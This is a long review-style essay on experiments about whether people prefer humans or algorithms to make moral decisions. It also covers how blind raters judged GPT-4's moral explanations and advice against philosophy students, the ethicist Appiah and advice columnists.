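People may also want someone who can make exceptions. In experiments with real money, *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (2022) found that people preferred humans with discretion to algorithms that rigidly applied fairness principles set by humans. They did so even though such an algorithm follows a rule, as critics of consequentialism often want, and does not maximise anything.

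Neither a rule-follower nor a maximiser can decide that a particular case calls for a different approach. Dietvorst and Bartels make a similar argument about why maximising might offend people. They argue that a maximiser pursues the same goal in every case, while people choose their goals according to the details. So what people dislike about machines may be better described as inflexibility than as consequentialism.

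People don't always mind rigid rules, though. In the study by Nyilasy and colleagues about forced labour in a clothing company's supply chain, participants were nearly indifferent between an AI and a human when the company had already adopted the rules. A ban on forced labour leaves little room for reasonable exceptions, but a principle about fair shares may need many, such as when one person did more of the work or needs the money more.

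### What real stakes add

People lose no money by objecting to a machine in a questionnaire. Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, collected both opinions of this kind and choices with money at stake. In three experiments, participants used Bigman and Gray's items to rate how permissible it was for either a human fund manager or an algorithm to choose which companies a fund invests in. Ratings were higher for the human each time, by 0.31, 0.62 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale.

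In the fourth experiment, 705 people chose either a group of knowledgeable humans or a real algorithm to forecast share prices, and their pay doubled if their choice was more accurate. Fifty-two percent chose the algorithm, so there was no sign of a general aversion to algorithms.

We can't credit the money alone, because the question changed too. Someone can think that algorithms forecast prices well and still not want one to decide whether their pension should include coal companies. Beliefs about accuracy probably mattered as well. When the researchers told another 743 people that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well, a small majority (57%) chose the humans.

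These experiments also test whether people object more when a decision is morally charged, and the results are inconsistent. In the paid choice, fewer people picked the algorithm for morally controversial companies than for ordinary ones (47.8% against 56.5%), but this difference disappeared in the next experiment. In one of the rating experiments the pattern was reversed, and people rated the human higher than the algorithm by 0.51 points for controversial companies and 0.77 for ordinary ones. Dietvorst and Bartels also cite a study by Jago (2019), in which people expected more ethical outcomes from humans in five fields, with no significant difference between fields.

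In the paid forecasting task, the money belonged to the person choosing, so a bad choice was imprudent but wronged no one. The choice becomes a moral one when someone else bears the consequences. Gogoll and Uhl (2018) had participants delegate a task that affected another person's pay, and Niszczota and Kaszás cite this experiment as further evidence that people are averse to machines in moral matters. The real stakes matter because people who only imagine a case may state objections they would not act on. When another person's pay depends on the choice, choosing a worse performer can harm that person. However, the sums in such experiments are small, so the results provide little evidence of what people would do when a life is at stake.

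### Whether the objection grows with the stakes

Filiz and colleagues expected people to drop their objection when the stakes are high and they know that the algorithm does better, because people think harder about serious decisions. They asked each of 143 German students to assign one of six jobs to either an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm was always more likely to succeed (70% against 60%). Three of the jobs could have grave consequences (driving, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files), while the other three were dating, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

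The result was the opposite of what they expected. For the grave jobs, 51% of the students chose the algorithm, compared with 71% for the other jobs (p = 0.014). The students also rated how serious their job was from 0 to 10, and the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by about 4 percentage points with each extra point (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Choosing the expert cost 40 cents on average, whatever the job. More students accepted that cost when the imagined consequences were worse, which is when a patient or defendant would most need the better performer.

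The experiment was small, with 22 to 25 students per job. The grave jobs also raise moral questions about harm and punishment that a weather forecast does not, so gravity is not the only difference between the jobs.

Dietvorst and Bartels tried to separate importance from morality. They had about 400 people consider six ways of choosing between two groups, from who gets shop coupons to whom a helicopter rescues from a flood. Participants read that a person and an algorithm would perform equally well, then said which they would prefer and rated how important each decision was and how closely it touched their moral convictions. People with stronger moral convictions about a decision were more likely to want a human, even when the analysis held importance constant. Importance added little, and its effect vanished when the analysis also allowed for the type of decision. For the least moral decisions,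 the average preference leaned slightly towards the algorithm. (The published table of averages labels these six decisions with the names of the insurance decisions from earlier studies, so it doesn't show which rating belongs to which.)

The seriousness of a decision may therefore matter mainly because serious decisions tend to be moral ones. Other evidence on seriousness is mixed. Filiz and colleagues mention an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied how much an algorithm's error would hurt someone, for instance by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, and found that this did not affect aversion to the algorithm. But those participants did not know that the algorithm was the better option.

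The size of the algorithm's advantage may also matter. When the task was reading medical scans, 11 of 24 students (46%) rejected an algorithm that was 10 percentage points better than the doctors. In Bigman and Gray's study, only 28% rejected HealthComp when it was 20 points better than Dr. Jones. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the size of the advantage probably makes some difference.

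### When the human may be biased

People see some advantages in machines, including impartiality. In the first study in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager decides whom to hire and another where an AI does. They rated the AI as more impartial, with an average of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is). Yet 77% wanted the manager to decide on their own application, and one participant complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Participants also thought they would have a better chance of getting the job if the manager decided.

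The second study made the human's bias explicit. The 369 participants chose between a computer program that ignored demographic characteristics and a human who favoured people with certain ones, for decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human's bias would help them, 63% chose the human. The share was 37% when they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, and 19% when it would hurt them.

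People here mostly chose whoever was likely to give them what they wanted. If they had valued impartiality for its own sake, more of them would have chosen the impartial program over a human biased in their favour. Still, 37% did so, which means self-interest doesn't explain everyone's choice.

A hint of bias had less effect. In the third study, 318 people imagined being a shop manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on, and chose whether a human or an AI would interview them and make the hiring decision. Only 19% of the respected managers chose the AI, compared with 41% of those who were looked down on, so most of the second group still chose the human. They may have hoped to win the interviewer over, which is harder when the study states outright that the decider prefers other kinds of people. Claudy and colleagues say the preference for humans reverses when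 people think of human bias, but it reversed only in the second study.

### Jurors who hear from a judge and an AI

People seem likely to resist an AI's advice in court, especially when the defendant deserves sympathy. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested this in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide sentences. Participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. An experienced judge and an AI always gave opposite recommendations, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

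Participants did not favour prison more when the judge recommended it (p = 0.75), as they would have done if they had deferred to the judge. This was true even in the case of domestic violence, where the researchers had predicted that they would. The violence itself had a large effect, lowering the average from 5.20 to 3.43. A second experiment, about a defendant who killed his mother when she had terminal cancer, also found no preference for the judge's recommendation. The researchers preregistered both experiments.

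These results show that people did not give the judge's opinion more weight than the AI's, but they may have given no weight to either. Adding groups that heard from only the judge or only the AI would test this better than adding a group that saw no recommendations, because two conflicting recommendations of equal weight could cancel out and leave the average unchanged. The first experiment also excluded 948 of its 1,735 participants for getting details of the case wrong, so its result describes only the more attentive minority.

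The participants made the final decision themselves and only had to consider the AI's view. By contrast, in studies that let the machine decide, people have often preferred a human. Watamura and colleagues cite one in which people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one to rule on their divorce, and another in which they rated a human judge's decisions as procedurally fairer across three kinds of case. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people placed equal trust in a human judge and a robot judge that showed empathy towards the defendant. That supports the idea that a lack of feeling counts against machines, which Bigman and Gray did not confirm when they used an emotional recording of HealthComp.

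### Having seen computers do the job

In the surveys by Kramer and colleagues, scales measuring traits such as empathy, political conservatism and willingness to take risks did not consistently predict who would let a computer decide. People were more favourable if they thought computers were good at complicated tasks, or if they had heard of computers doing the particular job, though this second link was inconsistent. Having heard of computers doing the job was associated with preferring a computer in 16 of 18 types of decision in a survey of 98 people, but in only 7 in a repeat with 100 people.

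People may favour computers for familiar uses because familiarity makes them comfortable, or because they have heard mostly about the jobs that computers do well. Kramer and colleagues' experiments on kidney exchanges give some support to the second explanation. When 154 people imagined learning from a trusted authority that computers already ran some exchanges, those who heard nothing else moved 0.78 points towards computers. Those who also heard that there was too little data to say whether computers did better moved 0.29 points towards humans. If familiarity worked only by making people comfortable, the information about missing data should not have reversed its effect. People seem to have taken the use of computers in exchanges as a sign that computers do the job well.

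The gap in Bigman and Gray's driving study may therefore shrink somewhat as self-driving cars become more common, if people hear that the cars drive well.

### Matching the explanations to the results

The effect of training an employee to maximise supports Dietvorst and Bartels' explanation over perceived mind, because the training did not change the employee's ability to think or feel. But it may have made the employee seem colder, and Dietvorst and Bartels did not measure perceived mind. People's preference for humans over rule-following algorithms supports the explanation that they want discretion, since those algorithms were not maximising. The results on biased deciders are mostly about self-interest, and the kidney exchange results are about who does the job better. Filiz and colleagues' finding on gravity counts against explanations based only on competence, because the students in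 their study knew that the algorithm was more likely to succeed and still rejected it most often where failure would be worst. This finding fits both an objection to maximising in moral matters and an unwillingness to leave grave decisions to something without feelings.

Some results fit none of these explanations well. If people object to algorithms because they maximise or because they lack feeling, they should object less to one that picks ordinary shares than to one that picks controversial ones. In one large experiment they objected more. Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that judging ordinary companies takes more moral skill because their faults are less obvious, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The Japanese jurors' responses are also hard to explain. The defendant was a woman who had killed a violent husband, and people should especially want a judge with feelings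 and discretion in such a case, but the jurors gave the judge's view no more weight than the AI's.

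## Blind ratings of GPT-4 against ordinary people

In the experiments on deciders and advisers, participants knew when they were judging a machine. The survey by Aharoni and colleagues instead had participants judge GPT-4's moral reasoning without knowing its source, and later try to tell which reasoning was GPT-4's.

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and matched them to the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 299 finished the survey, the number given in the article's abstract. Thirteen of these failed simple checks, such as naming the colours of the American flag, so the results describe 286 people. The researchers correctly predicted that participants would rate GPT-4's passages higher, but wrongly predicted that they would be unable to tell which ones it had written.

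### Where the passages came from

The passages were about ten acts. Five were moral transgressions, such as shooting a dog. Acts of this kind usually harm someone, and people regard them as wrong whatever the authorities say. The other five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, only broke a social convention.

The human passages came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, who explained "in a few sentences" why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters picked the best answers, based partly on whether an answer gave a moral reason and how much the raters agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same question but initially wrote much more than the students, so the researchers told it to be as direct as possible and to stay within 600 characters. They then kept its first answer about each act, rather than picking the best of many as the raters had done with the students'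 answers.

The researchers also corrected grammar in both sets of passages and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which GPT-4 had used to begin almost every answer.

The two passages about the armed robbery show the kind of choice participants faced. The student wrote 46 words and objected that the man "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 used 58 words, called the act a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and added that spending the money on drugs would prolong "a cycle of addiction and harm". The scenario does not mention whether the victim works hard or handed over any money, so the student embellished a little. GPT-4 kept closer to the facts and used more abstract words, and a reader could prefer its passage for either reason.

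### How the scores work

Participants answered ten questions about each pair of passages. For each question, the researchers scored a choice of GPT-4 as −1, a choice of the student as +1 and no preference as 0, and added up the scores across the ten pairs. A participant's total on a question could range from −10, if they always chose GPT-4, to +10, if they always chose the student.

Suppose someone agrees more with GPT-4 about five of the acts, agrees more with the students about three, and has no preference about the remaining two. Their agreement score is:

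5 × (−1) + 3 × (+1) + 2 × 0 = −2

The average agreement score was −2.10, so over ten pairs, raters chose GPT-4 about two more times than the students on average. A score of −2 could come from choosing GPT-4 six times and the students four times, or from choosing GPT-4 twice and having no preference about the other eight pairs.

The table shows the averages for all ten questions. An asterisk marks a score that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

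| Question | Average score (negative favours GPT-4) |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 |
| More rational | −2.40 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 |
| More fair | −1.12 |
| Better person | −1.08 |
| Less emotional | −0.34* |
| Less biased | −0.21* |
| More compassionate | 0.01* |

The researchers combined the ten scores into a measure of overall quality and reported a large effect in GPT-4's favour (r = −0.64). This sounds like a wide gap, but the average of the ten scores in the table is only about −1.3. The explanation lies in how they calculated r. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by how far their scores are from zero and checks whether those who favoured GPT-4 outweigh those who favoured the students. The test produces a z-score, and dividing it by the square root of the number of participants gives r:

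−10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64

Because the test uses ranks, r mainly reflects how consistently participants favoured the same side. If every participant had favoured GPT-4 by a single choice in ten, r would have reached its maximum. The result is good evidence that most people favoured GPT-4, but their preference was not very strong.

All 286 people also read the same ten pairs of passages, so adding participants would not have shown how GPT-4 does with other passages. Aharoni and colleagues recommend that future studies collect several answers to each question, because an LLM's answers vary between attempts.

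### Where GPT-4 led and where it did not

GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence and rationality. On the questions about who was more virtuous or a better person, it led by only about one choice in ten. These questions come closest to the comparative moral Turing test, which requires a tie to pass, and GPT-4 did somewhat better than that.

The researchers found no reliable difference between GPT-4 and the human writers in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed. For bias, the result (p = 0.046) would have counted as significant in a study with one question. But asking ten questions raises the chance that at least one will show a difference by luck, so the researchers required p to be below 0.005 for each.

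The average score for compassion was almost exactly zero, but individual scores varied more than those for virtue (a standard deviation of 2.85 against 2.36). Many participants must therefore have preferred one passage to the other, and their preferences cancelled out.

A passage also scored higher on the overall measure of quality if it seemed less emotional. That is debatable in moral matters, and Bigman and Gray's participants seemed to count a lack of feeling against machines. The scoring makes little difference to the result here, because the average for emotion was close to zero.

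Aharoni and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence, and they compare it to psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music". They point out that GPT-4 scored well on rationality and intelligence but not on emotion or compassion. The comparison seems strained, because participants found GPT-4 about as compassionate as the students, who were presumably not psychopaths. Their stronger argument is that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral transgressions from conventional ones, as Aharoni found in earlier research, so GPT-4's ability to do so in writing is weak evidence that it understands why the distinction matters.

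GPT-4's lead was larger for the moral transgressions than for the conventional ones, with a median surplus of 0.90 choices out of five pairs compared with 0.40 out of five. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral judgements more impartially and with more nuance. The verdicts may also have mattered. The student and GPT-4 were both free to say that an act was not wrong, which is easier to say of a man who wears a skirt to the office than of an armed robber. When the two disagreed, participants may have chosen the verdict they agreed with and paid less attention to the reasoning.

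Some news coverage made the task sound harder than it was. Dolan (2024) wrote in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, on the news site PsyPost, that people often prefer the AI's responses "when faced with moral dilemmas". But a dilemma has serious considerations on both sides, and holding up a stranger for drug money has almost none in its favour. The passages also explained what was wrong with something another person had done, rather than giving advice. GPT-4's lead therefore shows that it can explain a mostly obvious judgement well. The experiment did not test whether people would like its answers to hard questions.

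### Picking out the computer

After rating the passages, participants said who they thought had written them, using a list of answers that did not include computers. The most common answer, from 153 of the 286 participants, was undergraduates. Only seven (2.5%) suggested an AI. The ratings were therefore blind for nearly everyone, although a few more participants may have suspected an AI but picked a listed answer.

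The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, which 72.4% of participants found very or extremely believable. Participants read the same pairs again, in a new order, and chose the passage they thought the chatbot had written.

They were fairly good at it. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the pair about someone setting a fire to 82% for the pair about someone trying on a shirt in a store, and averaged 71%. Only the result for the fire was too close to 50% for the researchers to rule out chance. In all, 80.1% of participants were right about more than half of the pairs. If everyone had tossed a coin, about 38% would have managed this. (The 80.1% is a share of people, so it does not mean that 80% of the guesses were correct.)

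GPT-4 therefore failed the original moral Turing test, despite passing the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its passages may have revealed which ones it wrote, but their results offer some evidence that quality was not the main clue. If it had been, people should have spotted GPT-4 more often in the pairs about moral transgressions, where its lead was larger. They were instead slightly less accurate for those pairs, at about 70% compared with 73% for the conventional ones (p = 0.02). The difference is small and depends on five pairs of each type.

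Participants themselves mostly mentioned more superficial clues. When asked how the human and computer passages differed, 70% selected word choice, 70% length, 58% emotion and 48% rationality. Grammar was selected by 37%, even though the researchers had corrected it. Participants already knew that a computer was involved when they answered, so some of their answers may describe what they expect of computers rather than what they noticed.

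Their written comments raise the same doubt. When explaining their guesses, 68% described the computer's passage at least once as more rational or less emotional than the human's. In the blind ratings, the same participants had rated GPT-4 as more rational but not reliably less emotional. Some of their comments may have drawn on the idea that computers are cold, which came to mind once they learned that a computer had written one of the passages.

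The design also made detection easier in one respect. Participants had already read every pair once, and GPT-4 had written half of the passages, while a class of students had written the other half. A habit of GPT-4's that was hard to notice in one passage could become obvious over ten. Someone reading a single unlabelled answer online has less evidence of who wrote it.

*A moral Turing test* (2026) reports similar accuracy in later experiments in which people read justifications written by humans or LLMs and tried to identify the source. Accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. The AI's text remained detectable even after the researchers made it sound more human.

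The contrast between 2.5% and 71% suggests that people can recognise AI writing fairly well when they look for it, but may not think to look. This may have changed since, because participants reported little recent use of chatbots (2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5), and regular users may be quicker to suspect one. Participants with heavier recent use were no better at guessing, but the researchers measured accuracy only after telling everyone that a chatbot was involved, so it is unclear whether experienced users would have suspected it sooner.

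### Would the same people ask a chatbot?

At the end of the survey, participants rated how willing they were to consider asking an AI, such as a highly trained chatbot, for moral advice. The average was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), where 3 meant "somewhat". They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62) or become conscious (2.28), and they leaned towards regulating the moral information that chatbots share (3.44).

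As a group, participants had attributed GPT-4's passages to somewhat more virtuous and trustworthy authors, but they were still rather unwilling to ask a chatbot about morality. They gave these answers after learning that a chatbot had written half of the passages. However, they may not have realised how often they had favoured it, because the procedure the researchers describe did not include telling them which guesses were correct.

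The two attitudes are compatible, because people can prefer a passage without wanting its author's advice. Participants did not say how willing they were to ask a philosophy student for moral advice, and the students might also have scored below 3. The score of 2.38 may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to ask strangers for moral advice. The published averages also don't show whether the people who most preferred GPT-4's passages were any more willing than the rest to ask a chatbot.

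Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may uncritically accept bad moral guidance from AI because they find it convincing. Their results support this worry more for unlabelled text than for chatbots that people choose to consult. Almost nobody suspected the unlabelled passages, while most participants seemed wary of asking a chatbot. But the experiment did not test whether anyone would follow bad guidance, since participants only compared passages and answered questions about them.

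### The objection that style explains the ratings

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, the journal that published the experiment, published a critical response titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. If its title is right, participants who seemed to favor GPT-4's moral reasoning mostly favored its writing style. The abstract describes the original experiment but does not include an estimate of how much of GPT-4's lead comes from style.

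The original experiment cannot rule out that style alone explains GPT-4's higher ratings, because every passage combined an author's reasons with that author's own style. If style were the whole explanation, the students' reasons would have been rated just as highly when written in GPT-4's prose, but participants never read such versions.

Other studies make the objection plausible. Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, found that LLMs' arguments used more complex grammar and vocabulary than human arguments, and more moral language. In *A moral Turing test*, the length of a response, its typing errors and its use of the first person all influenced how much people agreed with it and who they thought wrote it. If typing errors can make people less likely to agree with a moral argument, a polished style could plausibly win it some support.

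But two of those three influences are unlikely to explain much of GPT-4's lead, because Aharoni and colleagues had corrected grammar in both sets of passages and cut phrases such as "In my opinion". Length could still explain some of it, since GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' 324. The researchers varied the line spacing to make this less obvious, but 70% of participants later named length as a difference.

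In at least one pair, though, the student wrote more than GPT-4, since the students' passages ranged from 192 to 560 characters and GPT-4's from 331 to 467. The researchers have made their data public, so anyone could check whether GPT-4's lead shrinks or disappears where the student's passage was longer. With only ten pairs, the result would only be suggestive. A new experiment with passages of equal length would be a better test, and the researchers recommend one.

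Even that would not be conclusive, because a longer passage can contain more reasons. Aharoni and colleagues note that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. In the robbery example, "personal autonomy" is more formal than anything the student wrote, but it also refers to a wrong the student did not mention. The moral language that Carrasco-Farre found in LLM arguments poses the same problem. An argument that mentions rights may just sound more serious, or it may be better because the case is about rights.

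The pattern of scores fits the objection fairly well. Formal, well-organised prose should make an author seem intelligent and rational, and GPT-4's lead was largest on those qualities. That good impression could then have raised its ratings for virtue and trustworthiness. Participants who favoured GPT-4 on one question tended to favour it on others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.82). But better reasoning by GPT-4 would have produced much the same pattern.

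Style may also explain some of the agreement scores. When both passages describe robbery as wrong, a reader who agrees with both may choose the better-written one. Style may matter less when the verdicts differ, since a reader can admire a passage and still reject its claim. The scores would be more informative if the researchers had separated these two kinds of pairs.

Style probably explains part of GPT-4's lead, but the experiment can't show how much. Researchers could find out by having someone rewrite each student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's style, then asking new participants to rate all four versions blind. If the ratings followed the style regardless of the reasons, the objection about style would be right.

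If people rated GPT-4's answers more highly because of their phrasing, it would still have passed the comparative test, but passing would mean less, because an AI could use the same phrasing to win people over with bad reasons.

### What the students stand for

The abstract describes GPT-4's reasoning as superior to that of "humans", but the humans were undergraduates near the start of a philosophy course. Choosing their best passages made them harder to beat, but couldn't make up for what the whole class lacked, such as long practice in moral argument. The students may also have put little effort into a few sentences about T-shirts and pizza boys, in which case even their best answers would understate their ability. The two raters may also have had a different idea of a good answer from the participants, whose average age was 47.

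The comparison shows that GPT-4 could write short moral explanations, in one attempt per act, that American adults liked slightly better than the best ones from a class of beginners. Its lead might vanish against people who practise ethics for a living. Aharoni and colleagues suggested testing it against graduate students or faculty in philosophy. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT's moral reasoning with a professional ethicist's.

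## Blind ratings of AI advice against professional ethicists and columnists

Advice columnists are a harder comparison for an AI than a class of beginners, because they answer moral questions for a living and usually choose letters about problems on which sensible people disagree. Appiah, whose column appears in all three main comparisons, is also a professor of philosophy and law at New York University.

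The comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results may not apply to current models.

### From ordinary Americans to Appiah

Dillion and colleagues compared AI with both ordinary people and a professional. In their first study, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgements written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by a representative sample of Americans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found the AI's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often. The differences were small, but GPT-3.5 was already an old model, and it was compared with a broader group of people than the philosophy students in the GPT-4 comparison.

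In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. They judged GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than his, according to the abstract. The preprint's title was a question followed by *GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. The published title replaces "outperforms" with "rivals", which better describes a slight lead.

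News reports disagree about whether people rated GPT-4o's responses as more nuanced than Appiah's. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reported that they did, while The Decoder reported no significant difference. The Decoder is probably right, since the published abstract lists four qualities on which GPT-4o led and nuance is not one of them.

Participants in both studies could often tell which texts came from an AI, so GPT failed the ordinary moral Turing test, though it passed the comparative one. The experiment by Aharoni and colleagues had the same result. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its higher ratings.

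### The same columnist, with the style matched

Differences in wording make it hard to tell whether people preferred GPT-4o's advice or the way it was worded. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce this problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah. They collected the data for this pilot study in autumn 2023, and Terwiesch and Meincke published a first account that October.

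The researchers used 20 dilemmas the column published between May and August 2023. One reader asked whether to tell a 100-year-old woman that she was about to lose her lifelong home. Another asked how to divide two Taylor Swift tickets among four fans, and another asked whether to have children despite climate change. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist who answered readers' questions in the first person, usually in three or four paragraphs. They also included in the prompt one of Appiah's replies, about a mother who planned to disinherit any child who married outside the faith, but not the letter he was answering.

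The researchers revised the prompt many times to match the length and layout of Appiah's replies, without assessing the quality of the advice, and then generated one reply to each letter. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

GPT-4's replies were closer to Appiah's in length than in voice. In the sample reply, Appiah consults a scholar of Jewish law, cites Maimonides and decides that the mother's plan is "too close for comfort" to coercion. GPT-4 told a man with a secret trust fund that his situation "indeed poses an ethical quandary, one that swirls around issues concerning honesty". Someone who knew the column well could probably have told the two apart.

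Three panels judged the advice: 100 people recruited online through Prolific, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 17 experts from academia and the clergy. Some rated the usefulness of single replies from 1 to 7, and the rest chose between two replies, all without knowing the source.

When people rated the replies singly, there was no detectable difference between the two sources (d = 0.08 in GPT-4's favour). The average ratings in the 2023 account were almost identical within each panel:

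| Panel | Appiah | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 |

A study may find no difference because it was too small. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.26-point lead for Appiah to a 0.48-point lead for GPT-4 on the seven-point scale, so the evidence that GPT-4 was not much worse is fairly good overall. It is weaker for the expert raters alone, because only six of them rated single replies.

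When forced to choose, participants picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time overall, a small but statistically significant lead (p = 0.035). Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and MBA students 51.3%. Only the online participants' share differed significantly from an even split.

The data do not show that people with more training in ethics are less impressed by GPT-4. Converted to percentages, the published confidence intervals are roughly 34% to 75% for the experts and 43% to 60% for the students, and both include the online participants' 59.6%. With 11 experts making 110 choices in total, the experiment could have detected only a very large preference.

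GPT-4's tie with Appiah in the ratings and its lead in the choices may also reflect the same small difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.08 standard deviations means that a random rating of GPT-4's advice would be higher than one of Appiah's about 52% of the time. At the upper end of the confidence interval (d = 0.30), the figure is 58%, so a true preference of 57% is compatible with the ratings. Forced choices can also reveal small preferences more easily, because the same person reads both replies and must pick one.

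The tie that Meincke and colleagues found does not contradict the slight lead for AI that Dillion and colleagues found. The Dillion study had 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, so it could detect a difference that the Meincke study, with fewer than 200 raters and 20 dilemmas, would miss.

### Columnists who entertain

GPT-4 did much better against a mixed group of columnists. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, chose five letters at random from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. They asked GPT-4 to answer each letter, without telling it to be empathetic or imitate anyone, and kept its first response. They removed phrases that revealed who or what was writing.

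About 400 participants each read one letter with both replies, then said which reply was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better. About three-quarters favoured ChatGPT, the researchers later wrote in The Conversation.

GPT-4's replies averaged 281 words, against 142 for the columnists', and the extra length could have made them seem more thorough and caring. So the researchers repeated the survey with 401 new participants and limited each GPT-4 reply to the length of the columnist's. GPT-4 still won on all five questions, though The Decoder described its lead as slightly smaller.

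The article shows the shares only in a chart, but the test results for the second survey allow us to calculate them. With 400 valid responses to a question with two possible answers, the test statistic t depends only on p, the share who chose GPT-4:

t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p) / 399)

For the question of which reply was better, t was 10.2, which gives a proportion of about 73%. The same calculation gives 77% for complete, 75% for balanced, 74% for helpful and 69% for empathetic. It also reproduces the 85% that the researchers report for another question, which suggests the method is sound. Length therefore explains little of GPT-4's lead in this study.

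Tone may explain more. In one letter in The Conversation, a marine biologist studying dolphins in California wrote that her boyfriend had moved to the Rocky Mountains and that she thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. GPT-4 called her situation "incredibly challenging" and suggested that the couple might find "a coastal town near mountains" or, failing that, might have to put their careers first. The columnist opened with "What the hell are you talking about?" and told her to "pull yourself together and give it a whirl".

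Most readers would call GPT-4's reply more empathetic and more balanced. But the columnist recommended a definite step, a six-month trial, and noticed that the biologist had already been wrong once about what she was capable of feeling. The columnist was also writing to entertain thousands of readers, which partly explains the scolding, while GPT-4 wrote only for the biologist. Participants who compared the two replies as personal advice were therefore judging only part of what the columnist was trying to do.

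Even so, they could not tell which reply came from the computer. In the first survey 54% guessed correctly, and in the second 49%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment did better (71%), perhaps because they had ten pairs to learn from instead of one.

When asked whether they would want a human or a computer to answer a social dilemma of their own, 77% of participants in the first survey and 85% in the second chose the human. They knew by then that a computer had written one of the two replies, but not which one. Howe and colleagues suggest that some might have answered differently if they had learned that the reply they preferred was ChatGPT's.

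### Whether a better opponent narrows the lead

A reader choosing between two replies responds to every difference between them, including their reasons, clarity, warmth and length. An amateur who writes a few quick sentences may do worse than the AI on all of these. A professional should do worse less often on clarity and reasons. If the AI must also write in the professional's style, differences in length and layout mostly disappear, leaving only the advice and some traces of voice. When the remaining difference is small compared with differences in readers' tastes, choices move towards an even split.

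This reasoning is plausible, but the results only partly support it. The table compares the studies by the share of choices that went to GPT-4. Each "no preference" answer from the students counts as half a choice for each side.

| Comparison | Human writers | What the researchers matched | Question | GPT-4's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Best answers from a philosophy class | Grammar | Agree with more | 60.5% |
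| Howe and colleagues, second survey | Ten columnists | Length | Better | 73% |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot, online participants | Appiah | Length, layout and partly voice | More useful | 59.6% |

GPT-4's lead over Appiah in the pilot was about as large as its lead over the students. If the quality of the human writer were decisive, we would expect a smaller lead over Appiah. The students may have had an easier task, since their best answers about an obvious wrong such as armed robbery may have been hard to improve on. People were also asked whether they agreed with the students' passages, but how useful they found Appiah's.

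The drop from 73% against the columnists to 59.6% against Appiah fits the reasoning better. GPT-4's share was lower still, at 53.7%, in the unlabelled condition of the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, which used the same replies and more participants. But Appiah is a philosopher who is rarely harsh with his readers, and GPT-4 was also instructed to write like him, so either difference could explain the drop. To separate them, researchers would need GPT-4 to answer the same letters in its usual style and in Appiah's, and compare each version with his replies and with replies from ordinary people.

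Imitating Appiah may even have lost GPT-4 some votes. OpenAI trained it partly on human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that people like, and Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that its strong ratings may result from this. Asking people which reply they prefer is similar to that training, and a prompt that replaces GPT-4's usual style with a philosopher's removes some of the training's benefit.

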